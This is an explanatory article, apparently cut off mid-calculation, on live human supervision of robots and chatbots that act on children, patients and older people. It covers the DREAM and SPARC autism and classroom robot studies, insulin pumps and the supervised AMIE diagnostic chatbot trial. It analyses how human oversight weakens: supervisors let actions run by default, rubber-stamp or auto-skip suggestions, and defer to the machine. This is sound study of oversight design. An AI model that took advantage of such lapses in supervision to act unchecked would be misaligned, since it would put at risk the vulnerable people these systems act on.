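# Real-time human supervision of autonomous systems that act on children, patients and older people

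## Who supervises, who is acted on, and what control requires

Real-time human supervision means that a person watches an autonomous system while it runs and can correct it, stop it or take over. It matters most where the system acts on people who cannot easily judge or resist what it does. Examples include a robot that leads a child through exercises, a chatbot that talks with a lonely patient and a pump that doses insulin overnight.

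In a therapy session, a child with cerebral palsy, a disorder of movement and posture caused by damage to the developing brain, sits facing a humanoid robot about 58 centimetres tall. The robot raises both arms and asks her to copy the pose. A therapist sits to one side with a tablet that shows the next exercise and a pause button. When the child's face tightens, the therapist presses the button. The robot and its software are the system. The therapist is the supervisor, the person who is responsible for watching the system and can correct, stop or replace its actions. The child is the recipient, the person the system acts on.

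One person can both supervise a system and be acted on by it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) examines automated insulin delivery, in which a control algorithm reads a glucose sensor and adjusts a pump for someone with type 1 diabetes. An adult who wears the pump has both roles until she falls asleep, when the pump keeps running without her supervision. For a child, the supervisor may be a school nurse or a parent, who may have no medical training. In a hospital, the role can pass between colleagues. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026) describes a bedside robot that provides physical support while the nurse remains responsible for the care, and proposes a display that shows the whole team who may currently operate the robot.

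Engineers study logs over weeks and retune the algorithm, and compliance officers check that everyone follows the rules. Gaube and colleagues count both as layers of oversight. The work of engineers and compliance officers may prevent later faults, but only the person watching live can respond to a fault as it happens.

### What vulnerability changes

An adult who finds a robot's grip too tight says so or pulls away. Designers of ordinary machines rely on such corrections, mostly without thinking about it. A recipient is vulnerable if nobody can rely on them to make these corrections.

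Sometimes the recipient does not notice the error, or the error leaves them unable to respond. Too much insulin, for example, can cause seizures and loss of consciousness. Other recipients notice the error but cannot say so. Many children with cerebral palsy have dysarthria, or weak control of the speech muscles, and a robot's speech recogniser may fail to detect the word "stop" when they say it. Limited movement can also keep a child from turning away. About 30 percent of children with cerebral palsy have an intellectual impairment, according to *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy* (Zhaisanbek, Karibzhanova and colleagues, 2025), and those with the most severe forms are less likely to undergo a cognitive assessment. So the therapist may not know how much the child understands of what the robot is asking.

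Recipients who could object may still stay silent. Wilson (2022) points out in *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* that people may be shy about asking for help, or unsure whether they are allowed to. A robot that waits for an explicit request can therefore help too late.

Consent also works differently when a parent or guardian gives it on the recipient's behalf, usually before the session and to a general plan. A proxy in the waiting room cannot withdraw consent in the middle of a movement, as an adult patient who consented for herself could, so somebody has to watch for signs that the recipient wants to stop.

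The control a supervisor needs also depends on whether the system's actions can be undone. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that a person can overrule the ranking and report the fault to the supplier. A committee can still act before the output affects the applicant. But a robot lifting a patient acts on the patient directly, and an insulin dose cannot be removed once it is in the body.

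Recipients can often still make choices for themselves, and Wilson's main worry is that assistance will take those choices over. He cites a project in which visually impaired co-designers rejected a guide robot that would approach whenever it detected that someone needed guidance, because they wanted to decide that themselves. His paper is a design argument, and he concedes that the field still lacks a measure of whether a robot supports or erodes a person's autonomy. But the same worry applies to supervision, because a supervisor's correction also affects the recipient. For example, a therapist makes a mistake if she halts a game the child is enjoying.

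### Degrees of autonomy

The idea of supervisory control comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. In his account, as described in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), automation turns an operator who acts from moment to moment into a supervisor who has tasks before, during and after the automated part. The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) credits him with distinguishing robots whose every movement a human controls from robots with partial autonomy.

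In teleoperation, a human controls the robot's actions directly, from the same room or from far away. A surgeon who moves instruments from a console is teleoperating, and the robot needs no autonomy. Wizard of Oz is teleoperation in which the recipient believes the robot acts by itself. In one study of children with cerebral palsy, a therapist controlled an animated stuffed animal in "wizard mode", making it chirp, chatter and move. Zhaisanbek and colleagues report that children became so attached to the toy that they asked, "Are we friends?"

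Under supervised autonomy, the system chooses and performs its own actions toward goals a supervisor has set, and the supervisor can override them. In NAOTherapist, for example, a rehabilitation program for the small humanoid robot NAO, clinicians tailor the plan to the child and the robot then runs the exercises. Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, sorts such systems into four levels. At the first level, a human sets a target and the robot only regulates its own state. At the second, it can carry out simple tasks such as grasping an object, and at the third, specialist tasks. At the fourth, it is as reliable as an expert and calls on a human only when it needs one. Li adapts the scheme from the levels used for self-driving cars and does not test it. Under this scheme, even a robot that does specialist work may need constant supervision, which eases only at the fourth level.

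Full autonomy means that nobody supervises while the system acts. Some home programmes for children with cerebral palsy come close to this. A therapist programs the session in advance and the robot later delivers it unsupervised, so the therapist cannot react to what happens during the session.

Another pair of terms, "in the loop" and "on the loop", describes the human's position in relation to each action. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) in effect distinguishes them by what happens if the human does nothing. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a human decides on it. With a human on the loop, the action goes ahead while the human monitors it and steps in when needed. The paper compares the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. A screen that waits for approval is a gate and one that allows a few seconds for a veto is a switch, though they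 may look almost identical to the person holding the tablet.

The wearer of an insulin system can be on the loop for one task and in the loop for another. The pump adjusts the background dose by itself, day and night, with the wearer on the loop. At mealtimes the wearer is in the loop, because the pump depends on them to enter the carbohydrates and accept or change the suggested dose. In supervised autonomy, a therapist may likewise be in the loop, approving each robot action on a screen, or on the loop, simply watching.

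Baum and Laux argue against ranking the gate above the switch just because every action through the gate needs human approval. A person who approves everything is in the loop but oversees nothing, and a prepared person on the loop may protect the recipient better. Having a human in the loop is therefore not enough to establish that a child is safe. Their argument is conceptual and does not show how often people approve actions without checking them.

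### How therapists run these robots in practice

Zhaisanbek and colleagues searched six databases for studies published between 2015 and 2025 in which a social robot supported cognitive, speech or communication therapy for children with cerebral palsy, and found 20. Ten were therapist-led, nine were mixed, and two were fully autonomous or did not specify a mode. In the mixed studies, therapists typically set the goals and the robot guided the exercises or gave feedback. The counts add up to 21, and the researchers do not explain why, so the proportions are a better guide to ordinary practice than the exact counts.

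Therapists took part in nearly all of this work, and most platforms depended on them for setup, monitoring or troubleshooting. These proportions are uneven enough that a miscount would not change the overall pattern. The review's autonomy ratings fit the same pattern, with nine robots rated semi-autonomous, six low and two high, and three without a usable rating. Even the highly autonomous robots needed caregivers to track progress and adapt the programme to the child.

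The labels are less clear about supervision. "Therapist-led" covers both robots under manual control and robots that played a fixed script, which require quite different things of the person in charge. The stuffed animal is labelled semi-autonomous although a therapist was running it. The review was also not designed to record whether the therapist could stop the robot in mid-action, or how quickly. The studies were mostly small, only one was a randomised controlled trial, and few of the children had severe motor or communication impairments. Supervision matters most for children with these impairments because they are the least able to correct a robot themselves, but the review provides the least evidence about them.

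### What makes control meaningful

A therapist can be in the room, and even in the loop, and still have little control over what the system does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, address this problem in the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments had endorsed "meaningful human control" without a theory of what it was. They start from the view of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include the machine, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

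One requirement they set is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and facts across a range of circumstances, including ones that have not come up yet. A therapy robot, for example, would have to stop if a child were in pain but carry on if she were only concentrating. Getting the right result so far is not enough. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly but turned out to be detecting snow in the background. A therapy robot that measured engagement by whether the child was facing it could fail in the same way if involuntary movements turned her head. The responsiveness required depends on the setting, and they suggest that a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a service robot in a shop.

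The other condition, tracing, requires at least one human who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The condition is not met if, for example, the programmers know a robot's weaknesses but assume that the clinic will handle them, while the therapist accepts responsibility but overestimates what the robot can do.

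This account explains well who is responsible for a system, but it is too permissive as a guide to supervising one, because the human it refers to may be a designer or even a legislator, far away in space and time. A well-made pump could meet both conditions while everyone in the house is asleep. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under meaningful control may serve bad ends.

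The more practical requirements for the person on the spot come from two sources. Sterz and colleagues ask for causal power, adequate knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Gaube and colleagues ask what information overseers receive and whether they can act on it. Combined and limited to what somebody could check before a session, these requirements reduce to five conditions: the supervisor can see the problem, understands it, and has the time, the authority and a working means to act.

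Seeing the problem depends on signals that can fail. A glucose sensor may read falsely low when the wearer lies on it, a Bluetooth link may drop, or a battery may run down. Evaluators can test this condition by staging a fault without warning and recording whether the supervisor notices.

Supervisors need to understand what a signal means and which response would help. For example, a parent compares the pump's reading with the child's shaking or sweating, and a therapist distinguishes an involuntary movement from a refusal. Long use of a system can weaken this understanding. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has come to assess risk the same way a warning system does, and so has difficulty noticing what the system misses. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that people may appear to supervise while deferring to the machine, even against common sense. Testing supervisors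 on recordings of both correct and faulty system behaviour would show whether they can still tell the two apart.

Live supervision works only if intervention latency, the time from the start of a fault to the moment a human correction takes effect, is shorter than the time the fault would take to cause harm if nobody intervened. Some functions, such as a car's emergency braking, act too fast for a person to supervise live, though a person can still set limits on them in advance.

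Supervisors need clear authority to intervene. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found two officially designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility. Sterz and colleagues suspect that people who must file a report after every override will sometimes let a doubtful output stand. A simple way to check whether authority is clear is to ask everyone in the room separately who may stop the robot and compare their answers.

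Finally, the control has to have an effect. Sterz and colleagues classify a broken stop button as a "pseudo-option", which leaves the supervisor able to watch but not intervene. Even a working stop button may be the wrong control. Stopping a robot while it is holding a patient's weight, or switching off a pump's automation when nobody is ready to take over the dosing, replaces one danger with another. Any test of the control therefore has to check what state the recipient is in after the stop.

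A supervisor has control only if all the conditions are met. A therapist who is fully informed about the system still can't control it if the button doesn't work. Two of the requirements in Sterz and colleagues' account, self-control and fitting intentions, are harder to check in advance. A supervisor can pass every test and still miss a fault a few days later because they are tired or bored.

When a condition for control is not met, who is to blame also changes. Sterz and colleagues argue that a supervisor who lacks the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a harm is not morally responsible for it, whatever the job description says. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a pilot has a duty to check, before entering the cockpit, that its systems will let him do what he ought to do. He is responsible for what follows if he skips the check, but if he makes it and an engineer has failed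 him, responsibility passes to the engineer. A therapist who has never tried the pause button is in the same position as a pilot who skipped the check.

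## Approving each action before the robot performs it

In pre-execution approval, the system shows the supervisor each action it is about to perform, and the supervisor accepts or rejects it. This lets the supervisor step in earlier than a pause button does, since a pause button can only interrupt something the robot has already started. Pre-execution approval suits a robot that works in turns, giving an instruction, waiting for the child and then responding, because the supervisor can look at each proposal during the gaps.

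Researchers on DREAM, a project funded by the European Commission that ran from 2014 to 2019, built a robot therapy system for young children with autism, a developmental condition that affects social communication. The child sits at a table facing a NAO robot and practises imitation, turn-taking and joint attention, which means looking where someone else is looking or pointing. Until then, therapists had mostly run such robots by remote control. In *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy*, Esteban, Baxter and colleagues (2017) argue that remote control requires an extra person and is too costly to sustain. They also rejected full autonomy, because the robot's choices would never be perfect and every action in therapy has to suit the child's state. They chose supervised autonomy, in which a supervisor could override each action before it began.

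### From the cameras to the therapist's screen

Three ordinary cameras and two Kinects, which also measure depth, record the child from around the table. Software tracks the toys and the joints of the child's upper body, estimates where the child is looking, and is designed to recognise facial expressions and speech. The child wears no sensors because autistic children are often sensitive to new clothing and equipment.

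The system then classifies the child's behaviour in two stages. First, classifiers trained on sessions that therapists had labelled estimate the probability of each behaviour the therapists consider relevant. Second, the system combines all of these probabilities, not only the highest, with the history of the session to estimate how engaged and motivated the child is and how well the task is going.

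The classifiers can also return a result saying that they identified none of the defined behaviours. The robot's controller receives this like any other result and has to choose the next action without the missing information. For cases in which the robot cannot act at all, Esteban and colleagues designed an internal alarm. The robot would switch to neutral behaviour, since freezing suddenly might look unnatural to the child, and ask the therapist for help. By 2019 the component meant to do this was keeping logs and relaying the therapist's overrides, but the alarm was still only planned. Without it, therapists had to notice for themselves when a proposed action was based on a failed classification.

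Wrong readings are harder to notice than missing ones, and the sensors had known weaknesses. In 2017 the speech recogniser worked only in English, but the later trial took place in Romania. Unless the engineers had changed this by then, a child who said "stop" in Romanian depended on an adult to act on it. The facial-expression readings were so unreliable that the researchers later left them out of their public dataset.

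The controller works from a script that therapists write beforehand. Each step gives an action for the robot and, where needed, the response expected from the child and the time allowed for it. The controller normally proposes the next step, but if the child has lost interest, it may be better to win back their attention first. According to DREAM's technical report *D6.3 Deliberative Subsystem* (2019), the therapist had to suggest such departures in the working system, and the researchers were still trying to teach the robot to propose them. Therapists could also rule out behaviours that might upset a particular child, so that they had fewer bad proposals to reject.

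The proposed action then appears on the therapist's screen, with the script on the left and buttons for other actions on the right. The therapist can start the action at once or choose a different one. If she does nothing, the robot performs the proposed action after a delay, which is called default execution. DREAM's screen resembles what Baum and Laux call a gate, but it works as what they call a switch, because the robot can act without the therapist's approval.

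Esteban and colleagues also discuss whether the child should notice when a therapist overrules the robot. She can do it openly, which can show the child that robots make mistakes as people do, or use agreed codewords so that the robot seems to act by itself throughout. They leave the question undecided. One reason to do it openly with a child who finds it hard to object is that the child then sees that an adult can stop the robot.

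### What the DREAM trials found

In the project's first phase, therapists controlled the robot remotely. Each child had six to eight sessions to establish a starting level, then eight with a human partner and eight with the robot, in random order. The robot did as well as the human or better in turn-taking, especially with children who had few skills to begin with. Most children did about equally well with either partner in joint attention, but the robot seemed less effective for imitation. Children looked at the robot more than at the human partner during imitation. Both helpful and unhelpful behaviours tended to appear more often when the robot was present.

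A person chose everything the robot did, so these results are about the robot as a teaching partner and don't test approval. Slow robot reactions and connection faults delayed the therapist's commands during this phase. Esteban and colleagues doubt that the delays affected the children much, but delays are a bigger problem for a supervisor who has a few seconds to cancel an action than for an operator who starts every action herself.

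A controlled trial of supervised autonomy followed in 2017 and 2018. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) describes 61 children aged three to six at three sites in Romania, 30 of whom worked with the robot and 31 with a human partner. The robot followed its script automatically. A second therapist sat behind the child, checked how the system interpreted the child's behaviour and corrected the robot's responses where necessary. The researchers kept the robot from learning during the trial so that its responses stayed consistent.

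The clinical results came out several years later in *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025), which reports two randomised trials. In the first, 69 children had 12 sessions in a clinic, and those who worked with the robot did as well as those in conventional treatment and were more engaged. This appears to be the trial that Billing and colleagues describe, although the numbers of children and sessions do not quite match. In the second, 63 children had five sessions with a simpler set-up meant for schools and homes, and outcomes were again equivalent. The researchers cautioned that no group of children went without therapy (The Star, *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working*, 2026). Some of the improvement in both groups may therefore have come with time.

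The most useful number for assessing supervision would be how often the therapists overrode the robot. Billing and colleagues describe the supervisor's job but do not count her corrections. Their public dataset, drawn from 306 hours of therapy, records the child's movements, gaze and task but not what the supervisor pressed. The abstract of the 2025 trials gives no count of corrections either. A robot that needed correcting once a session could produce the same clinical outcomes as one that needed correcting once a minute, but supervising them would be very different jobs.

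Seating also matters, because a supervisor who sits behind the child has a poor view of the child's face unless a screen shows it. The therapist's screen displayed the system's estimates of engagement and performance, but she was supposed to be checking those estimates. The other therapist, at the side of the table, could see the child better but was not running the robot.

The robot also did not save any staff in this trial. In the group without a robot, one adult was the child's partner and another sat at the side of the table. The robot replaced the partner but needed a supervisor, so each session still had two adults. DREAM aimed to reduce therapists' workload, and its researchers had a separate idea for doing so.

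### A robot that learns from its supervisor

SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) starts as remote control. The supervisor selects an action, the robot performs it, and the software stores the choice along with the situation in which she made it. The robot soon begins to suggest actions. The supervisor can accept a suggestion, replace it or let it go ahead by default, and the software learns from her decision. If the suggestions improve, she should have to press fewer buttons. The method also avoids the usual trial and error of machine learning, in which even one bad action could harm a child.

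In *SPARC*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues first tried the idea without children. Ten people from a robotics research group each supervised a robot teaching a second robot, which stood in for the child. The teaching robot could prompt, praise, give supportive feedback on a mistake or wait. It showed the supervisor each suggested action with a countdown and carried it out if the supervisor did not respond within three seconds. Each supervisor had one ten-minute session with a version that learned from them and one with a version that made random suggestions.

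Supervisors who used the learning robot first changed 31 percent of its actions, then 68 percent of the random robot's. Those who used the random robot first changed 50 percent of its actions, then 46 percent of the learning robot's, a difference that could be due to chance. The stand-in child did about equally well with either robot. Learning therefore reduced the number of interventions, but the size of the reduction depended on which robot supervisors used first, and random suggestions are easy to improve on. The researchers acknowledged that the method would not reduce the attention required of supervisors.

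### The 2019 school study

*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, by Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, reports a later test with 75 children aged eight to ten in two primary schools in Plymouth, England. Each child played a game about food webs on a large touchscreen, with a NAO robot on the other side. The game had ten animals that lost energy over time, and the child had to keep them alive by moving them to the right food. For 25 children, the robot was passive and gave only the initial instructions. For another 25, a teacher supervised the robot through SPARC. For the last 25, the robot applied what it had learned from the teacher without supervision.

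One psychology PhD student taught the robot in all 25 supervised sessions. She did not know the hypotheses or how the software worked, though she later became a co-author. Children with special educational needs also played, but the researchers excluded their data, so the study does not cover the children whose reactions a teacher would find hardest to read.

The robot had 655 possible actions, including moving one animal towards another, drawing attention to something on the screen, congratulating or encouraging the child and repeating the rules. It described each situation with 210 numbers, such as an animal's energy or the time since the child last touched an item. Comparing all 210 numbers each time would need a great many examples, so the teacher marked on her tablet which ones mattered for an action she chose. The software stored only those numbers, with the action and a reward of plus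 one or minus one. To make suggestions, it searched twice a second for stored situations similar to the current one and used their rewards to estimate which action would be welcome.

The researchers published a log of the first minute with the twenty-third child. It contains eight suggestions.

| Time | Robot's suggestion | Teacher's response | Seconds taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 s | Congratulate | Wait, at 7.6 s | 1.0 |
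| 14.6 s | Encourage | Accept, at 16.9 s | 2.3 |
| 20.6 s | Congratulate | Move the dragonfly towards the fly instead, at 23.4 s | 2.8 |
| 30.7 s | Encourage | Wait, at 31.8 s | 1.1 |
| 34.7 s | Repeat the rules | Wait, at 36.0 s | 1.3 |
| 38.3 s | Congratulate | Move the mouse towards the wheat, at 44.4 s | 6.1 |
| 51.4 s | Congratulate | Accept, at 52.3 s | 0.9 |
| 54.4 s | Congratulate | Wait, at 56.1 s | 1.7 |

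At 16.9 seconds, the child had just fed the fly, and the teacher accepted the robot's suggestion to offer encouragement. But a situation can change quickly. At 20.6 seconds, the robot proposed a congratulation while the child was trying, unsuccessfully, to feed wheat to the snake. Before the teacher answered, the child had fed the bird to the eagle and the bird had died. The teacher had the robot move the dragonfly towards the fly, as a hint about what dragonflies eat. The child picked up the dragonfly but tried to feed it an apple.

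The child had just failed twice to feed the grasshopper an apple when, at 44.4 seconds, the teacher chose to have the robot move the mouse towards the wheat. About six seconds later, the child fed the mouse correctly. The paper's main table lists the teacher's action as a replacement for the congratulation proposed six seconds before it. However, a version in the supplement includes a "reset" at 41.8 seconds, so that suggestion may already have disappeared and the teacher may have acted on her own initiative.

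Children with either active robot tried more of the correct pairings of animal and food than children with the passive one, and there was no significant difference between the supervised and unsupervised robots. The pairings they tried did not turn into more knowledge. The researchers tested the children before, during and after the game and calculated a learning gain:

gain = (final score − initial score) / (maximum score − initial score)

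A gain of 0.1 means the child closed a tenth of the gap to a perfect score. The average gain was 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.14 with the unsupervised one, and the analysis favoured no difference between them. Senft and colleagues point out that they compared the learned behaviour only with doing nothing, so simple hand-written rules, or even random actions, might have worked just as well.

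### Why the teacher's work did not shrink

The researchers had expected the teacher to accept more suggestions over time, reject fewer and start fewer actions herself. All three numbers stayed roughly flat over the 25 sessions. Yet she said the work had become easier, and by the later sessions she could type notes on a laptop while looking at the interface.

Her diary partly explains the mismatch. In the first three sessions she paid little attention to the robot's suggestions and concentrated on getting it to do the right thing. After the third she wrote, "I'm dismissing robot's suggestion more than I actually want to." From about the fourth session she considered more of the suggestions, but found the robot "a bit overwhelming". From about the twelfth she let it carry out many of them, although in the next session she noticed that it often suggested good things while she was "auto-skipping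 them". Near the end she found the robot really easy to control, but still tended to reject its suggestions "even when they are valid".

The researchers' main explanation is that the robot made suggestions too often, so she sometimes had no time to judge one properly. In the minute they published, a suggestion came every seven or eight seconds on average, while she was also following the child's game. Cancelling was the quick way to keep control. It was probably operating the tablet that became easier, and a count of accepted and rejected suggestions would not measure that.

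Her habit may also have hindered the robot's learning. The software gave a refused action a reward of minus one, whether she refused it because it was wrong or because she was busy. If she often refused good suggestions, she was teaching the robot that they were bad. Senft and colleagues do not test this, but it would help explain why the acceptance rate did not rise.

They suggest letting teachers control the learning settings as well as the robot's actions. A good first choice would be how often the robot makes suggestions, which a teacher could reduce while learning the interface or when a child needs more of her attention. The study had only one teacher, so we don't know whether others would have fallen into the same habit. Studies that measure workload in other ways fit better under the question of how many systems one person can supervise.

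### When silence counts as consent

A system that runs an action after a few seconds of silence guarantees only that the supervisor had a chance to vet it. She may have approved, but she could equally have been watching the child, still reading or unaware of the suggestion. Yet Senft and colleagues write that with SPARC "the teacher vets each of the robot's actions prior to its execution", and DREAM's technical report goes further, arguing that the method ensures the robot always performs the right action.

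The one published minute supports the claim fairly well. The teacher answered seven of the eight suggestions in under three seconds, and the two acceptances came after different delays, which suggests that she pressed a button both times. But the totals for the whole study do not separate suggestions she accepted from those that ran because time ran out, and the researchers acknowledge that she could not always evaluate each one. She usually responded to the pressure by cancelling suggestions, so the children probably missed some useful help and saw few unwanted actions. A more trusting supervisor who was typing notes would have let suggestions run.

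In the first SPARC test, supervisors may have let through some actions they would not have chosen. If the random robot chose evenly among its four actions, and a supervisor always had one of them in mind, 75 percent of its suggestions would have differed from the supervisor's choice. Supervisors changed only 50 percent of its actions if they supervised it first and 68 percent if they supervised it second. Sometimes more than one action would have been fine, which explains some of the gap. Actions that supervisors let through despite preferring another may account for the rest.

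In SPARC, the software treats any suggestion the supervisor does not cancel as acceptable and learns from it. An inattentive supervisor can therefore confirm a mistake without having seen it, making the robot more likely to suggest it again.

For the group with the unsupervised robot, the researchers replaced the teacher's tablet with software that accepted every suggestion after a short delay, as if the supervisor never answered. These children did as well as those with the supervised robot. So by the end of its training, the robot could be left to carry out its suggestions by default in a food-web game, where the likely mistakes were annoying or confusing. With 25 children, the result is weak evidence about rare errors and no evidence about actions that could injure someone.

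### Default refusal

The alternative is default refusal, in which the robot does nothing until the supervisor accepts a suggestion. This is safer in many cases, but not all. A robot that waits for permission to congratulate a child may lose the child's interest, and one that waits for permission to keep supporting a patient could let the patient fall.

Which default is better depends on what happens when the supervisor fails to respond. Call the chance that a suggestion is bad *q*, the harm from carrying out a bad action *H* and the loss from dropping a good one *L*. A missed suggestion then costs *qH* on average under default execution and (1 − *q*)*L* under default refusal, so default execution is better only if

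*qH* < (1 − *q*)*L*

If one in ten of the robot's suggestions is bad, letting it act without approval is worthwhile only if a bad action does less than nine times as much harm as missing a good one. A badly timed "well done" probably meets that condition. Moving a child's arm in a way that might hurt her does not, even if the robot is right 99 times out of 100, because an injury is far more than 99 times worse than a skipped exercise.

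The comparison assumes that supervisors miss equally many suggestions under both rules, which may not be true. Baum and Laux warn that someone who has to press "accept" before anything happens can get into the habit of approving everything. Default refusal then protects the child no better than default execution. Supervisors can also get into the habit of skipping suggestions automatically, as the teacher in Plymouth did.

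Default execution also saves less work than it seems to. A supervisor has to press a button for every bad suggestion under default execution and for every good one under default refusal, so default execution saves effort only if more than half the suggestions are good, which was not the case in the published minute. The teacher pressed a button nine times, including once to start a congratulation herself. Default execution would have saved her the two presses she used to accept suggestions, leaving seven. She turned down four suggestions with "wait", and under default refusal she could have ignored those, leaving five presses. Senft and colleagues did not try default refusal, and one minute is too little evidence to choose between the rules, but a robot that is still learning is likely to be wrong often. It would make sense to start with default refusal and switch to default execution for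 a particular type of action once the supervisor accepts most suggestions of that type.

A robot can use different defaults for different actions. It could give praise and reminders unless someone cancels them, but wait for the supervisor's approval before touching or moving the recipient. If waiting partway through a movement would be dangerous, as when a robot is holding a patient's weight, the supervisor has to approve the whole movement, including a safe way to end it, before it begins.

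### Robots that compose their own sentences

Some developers still use remote control. Therapy activities for the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, run as prepared sequences with a hidden operator. Their designers prefer this setup for its flexibility and safety. A human therapist supervised the robot in both of the 2025 DREAM trials, according to Scimex's *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*, a summary for journalists, so the trials do not show what would have happened without that supervision.

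Approval becomes harder if a language model writes what the robot says. The teacher in Plymouth could judge a suggestion at a glance because it belonged to one of seven familiar types and the robot's sentences were fixed. A supervisor has to read a new sentence in full because one wrong word can change its meaning for a child. At about four words a second, a twenty-word reply takes five seconds to read. With the three-second countdown of the first SPARC test, the robot would start talking before the supervisor had finished reading. Under default refusal, the child would wait at least five seconds for each such reply, plus the time the model takes to write it. Many young children would have turned to something else by then.

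Short replies would help, and so would letting the supervisor choose among a few prepared phrases. For a free conversation, a therapist could approve the topic and limits beforehand, then listen as the robot speaks and stop it if necessary. She would no longer be approving each sentence, and the child might hear the first few words of a bad one before she could react.

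## Watching a live session with the power to stop it

A supervisor who follows a conversation live can correct a bad reply before the recipient acts on it, and can end the chat before the next one appears.

Physicians in Boston supervised AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) in this way between April and November 2025. AMIE is a Google chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which Google funded. The patients were adults who could type their own objections, so they were less vulnerable than the children in the DREAM trials.

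### How the physicians watched

Each patient had booked an urgent care appointment at a large primary care practice and chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the symptoms, summarised its understanding so that the patient could correct it, and then presented possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician at the appointment received the transcript and a summary.

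During the chat, the patient stayed on a video call and shared their screen with a physician. The physician kept her own camera and microphone off and watched from start to finish. Seven physicians, all certified in internal medicine, served as supervisors over the course of the study. Their training covered four reasons to interrupt a chat, with a safety plan for each:

- There is immediate concern that the patient will harm themselves or someone else.
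- The interaction with the chatbot is causing the patient significant emotional distress.
- The supervisor sees a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
- The patient asks to end the session.

As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call. She answered questions and corrected any errors, including false statements the language model had made up (hallucinations). She then recorded whether she had interrupted the chat and why. The debrief mattered because the next safeguard, the clinician's review of the chat before the appointment, was unreliable. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned after appointments, they reported that they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand.

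As planned, the researchers also stopped recruiting after the first ten patients and read all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision was working. They made no changes and resumed recruiting. A pause like this gives other people a chance to find what a supervisor missed before more patients take part. But a problem that affects one conversation in ten has a 35 percent chance of not appearing in the first ten.

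### Why the reasons to stop should be fixed in advance

A supervisor without stop criteria has to decide during the conversation both whether something is wrong and whether it is bad enough to interrupt. Agreeing on criteria beforehand settles much of the second question. It also makes her authority to stop the session explicit, and makes it harder for researchers to reclassify an awkward case once they know how it ended.

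Some of AMIE's criteria require much more judgement from the supervisor than others. Anyone can recognise a request to end the session, but the supervisor has to decide what counts as "potential for clinical harm". Brodeur and colleagues kept the criteria broad so that they would apply to problems nobody had foreseen. But two physicians may interpret them differently, and the number of stops then depends partly on who is watching. Before a trial, supervisors could all judge the same recorded conversations and compare their answers.

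The fourth criterion needs a substitute when the recipient cannot speak or type. A therapist and the parents of a child with dysarthria could agree before the session that crying, or turning away twice, counts as a request to stop.

The physician in Boston was already on the call, so she could have started talking after a stop. But a distressed person who is home alone when their chatbot goes silent may be worse off than before.

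### One hundred conversations without a stop

Of the 114 patients who started, 100 completed the conversation. Seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the protocol, and five because the system failed. The other two were found to be ineligible during the chat because one had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health concern, although the clinic had recorded different reasons for their visits. Brodeur and colleagues count these two as exclusions, not safety stops, but supervisors of a real service would also encounter such patients and need to know what to do.

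The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 conversations, but on three occasions one of them made a remark to the patient, during the chat or at the end. One clarified the patient's symptoms and ruled out an emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had given a future date for a past operation. That error was visible on the screen, while the other two remarks seem to have covered things AMIE had left out. Omissions are harder to spot because a supervisor has to think of the question that AMIE did not ask.

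Most of the practical trouble came from the viewing set-up. Patients had to log in with a special username and password, then allow microphone access and screen sharing. Some needed a supervisor to talk them through it. They also needed a laptop or desktop computer, because the set-up did not work on a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits in those months, but only 39 percent of the participants analysed gave their age as 50 or over. Brodeur and colleagues think the computer requirement contributed to this. If so, the safety measure excluded some of the older people who might most need protection.

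Five of the seven supervisors agreed to an interview afterwards and said that they mostly just observed once a chat was under way. They found AMIE thorough, and its questions generally fitted their own reading of the case. Older patients took longer because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories. The supervisors worried that AMIE might later misjudge how urgent a case was, feed a patient's health anxiety or list too many diagnoses, and that clinicians might come to rely on it too much. One would expect supervisors to mostly observe a system that works well, but research on vigilance has found that attention can drift in such a role.

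Triage staff had already filtered out anyone who needed emergency care. The researchers excluded known pregnancies because of hospital rules, and mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them. They also excluded anyone under 18 and patients whose primary language was not English. No participant was sent on to emergency care, so the trial could not show how AMIE or its supervisors would deal with a patient who needed it. We can also learn little from it about the first stop criterion, since the people most likely to meet it were mostly absent. Patients knew that a physician was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues suspect that this made them less likely to challenge AMIE with, for example, claims they had found online.

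### What zero in 100 can establish

Suppose that every conversation has the same chance *p* of a stop, and that one conversation does not affect another. The chance of seeing no stops in *n* conversations is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5 percent:

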